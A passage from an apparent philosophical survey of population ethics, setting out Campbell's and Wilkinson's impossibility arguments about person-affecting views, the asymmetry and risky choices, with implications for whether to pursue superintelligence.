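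But hard rules have trouble elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in a further paper also titled *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, uses a case in which Ella exists whatever you do and you can create an enormous number of other people:

| Option | Ella | Each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −9 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Campbell proves that if harmless acts are always permissible, at least in choices where only people's number, identities and welfare matter, one of these must be true:

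- You may sometimes choose an option like the first, in which everyone has a bad life, when you could have given everyone a good one.
- You may have to choose an option like the third to spare Ella the harm of the first, though it leaves her even worse off.
- You may choose an option like the second, however many people could have been better off and however much better.
- Sometimes every option is wrong.

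He argues that the problem extends to the asymmetry itself, because if we needn't create happy people, we surely needn't make Ella worse off to create them. Thomas's hard rules with the beatpath method require option 3, but they require option 1 when options 1 and 3 are the only ones available. A defender of the total view would choose option 3 in either case and see nothing strange in it. A believer in the asymmetry will find it hard to explain why Ella must end up at −10 just because she could have had 1.

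Campbell thinks the third possibility is the easiest to accept, though still very hard to accept. If Ella stands for people alive today and the others for settlers, this possibility would mean that a small benefit to the living could justify withholding enormous benefits from any number of settlers who were going to exist anyway.

### Wilkinson's impossibility results

The wide rules favour building partly because later people would have better lives, even though they would be different people. Critics of longtermism often deny that this matters. Wilkinson compares an outcome that is great for present people and only okay for future people with one that is okay for present people and great for a different set of future people. Nobody is better off in the second outcome than they would have been in the first, so critics who hold a narrow person-affecting view have to give up the claim that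 the second is better.

His most telling result for such views uses a third outcome. In the simplest case, each outcome contains three people:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eli | Fay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great present | Great | Okay | Okay | – | – | – |
| Great future | Okay | – | – | Great | Great | – |
| Third outcome | – | Great | – | Okay | – | Okay |

Ana is the only person alive today. The argument runs as follows:

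1. Great future is not better than great present. Ana is the only person in both, and she is worse off in great future.
2. The third outcome is not better than great future. Dev is the only person in both, and he is worse off in the third outcome.
3. Great present is not better than the third outcome. Ben is the only person in both, and he is worse off in great present.
4. If outcomes with the same number of people can always be compared, each outcome in this circle is at least as good as the next. So all three are equally good.
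5. Now improve Cleo's life in great present from okay to great. The same people exist and one is better off, so the new outcome is better than before, and therefore better than the third outcome.
6. But Ben is the only person in both the new outcome and the third outcome, and he is worse off in the new one. The others in the new outcome have great lives, and the others in the third have okay ones. This is the same pattern as in step 1, so the new outcome should *not* be better.

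To avoid the contradiction, a critic has to deny that same-sized populations can always be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, or that an outcome is better if the same people exist in it, with some better off and none worse off. Wilkinson thinks each denial has significant drawbacks. The first may be the easiest to accept for someone who already treats neutrality as incomparability. But if same-sized populations of different people are incomparable, a future of great lives need not be better than an equally large future of mediocre ones.

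The result concerns which outcomes are better, so it doesn't directly refute a theory about what people ought to do. Thomas accepts that betterness is transitive, so he states his theory in terms of what we ought to choose. His wide rules also favour great future over great present, so they don't produce the circle.

Wilkinson extends the result to risky choices. Suppose great future is better than great present. A long shot would replace each future person's great life with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic life and an okay life otherwise. If the gap in welfare between a fantastic life and an okay life is more than a thousand times the gap between a great life and an okay life, the long shot raises every future person's expected welfare and leaves present people unaffected. If whatever is better for everyone in expectation is better overall, the long shot is better than great future,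 and so better than a guaranteed benefit to present people. A critic might deny that people should accept such gambles with their own lives. Wilkinson replies that even quite cautious people must accept some version of the gamble, unless they think a tiny drop in the chance of success can outweigh any improvement in the prize, however large.

To cover larger populations, Wilkinson adds the assumption that creating an extremely well-off person doesn't make an outcome worse when it would otherwise be an improvement. A large future of excellent lives can then be better than a smaller future of okay ones, even at some cost to the living. Someone who would forgo superintelligence because the people who would flourish with it are not the people who would live without it therefore has to reject at least one of these principles. But every future person in his cases has at least an okay life, so his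 results don't address the worry that superintelligence might fill the galaxy with misery.
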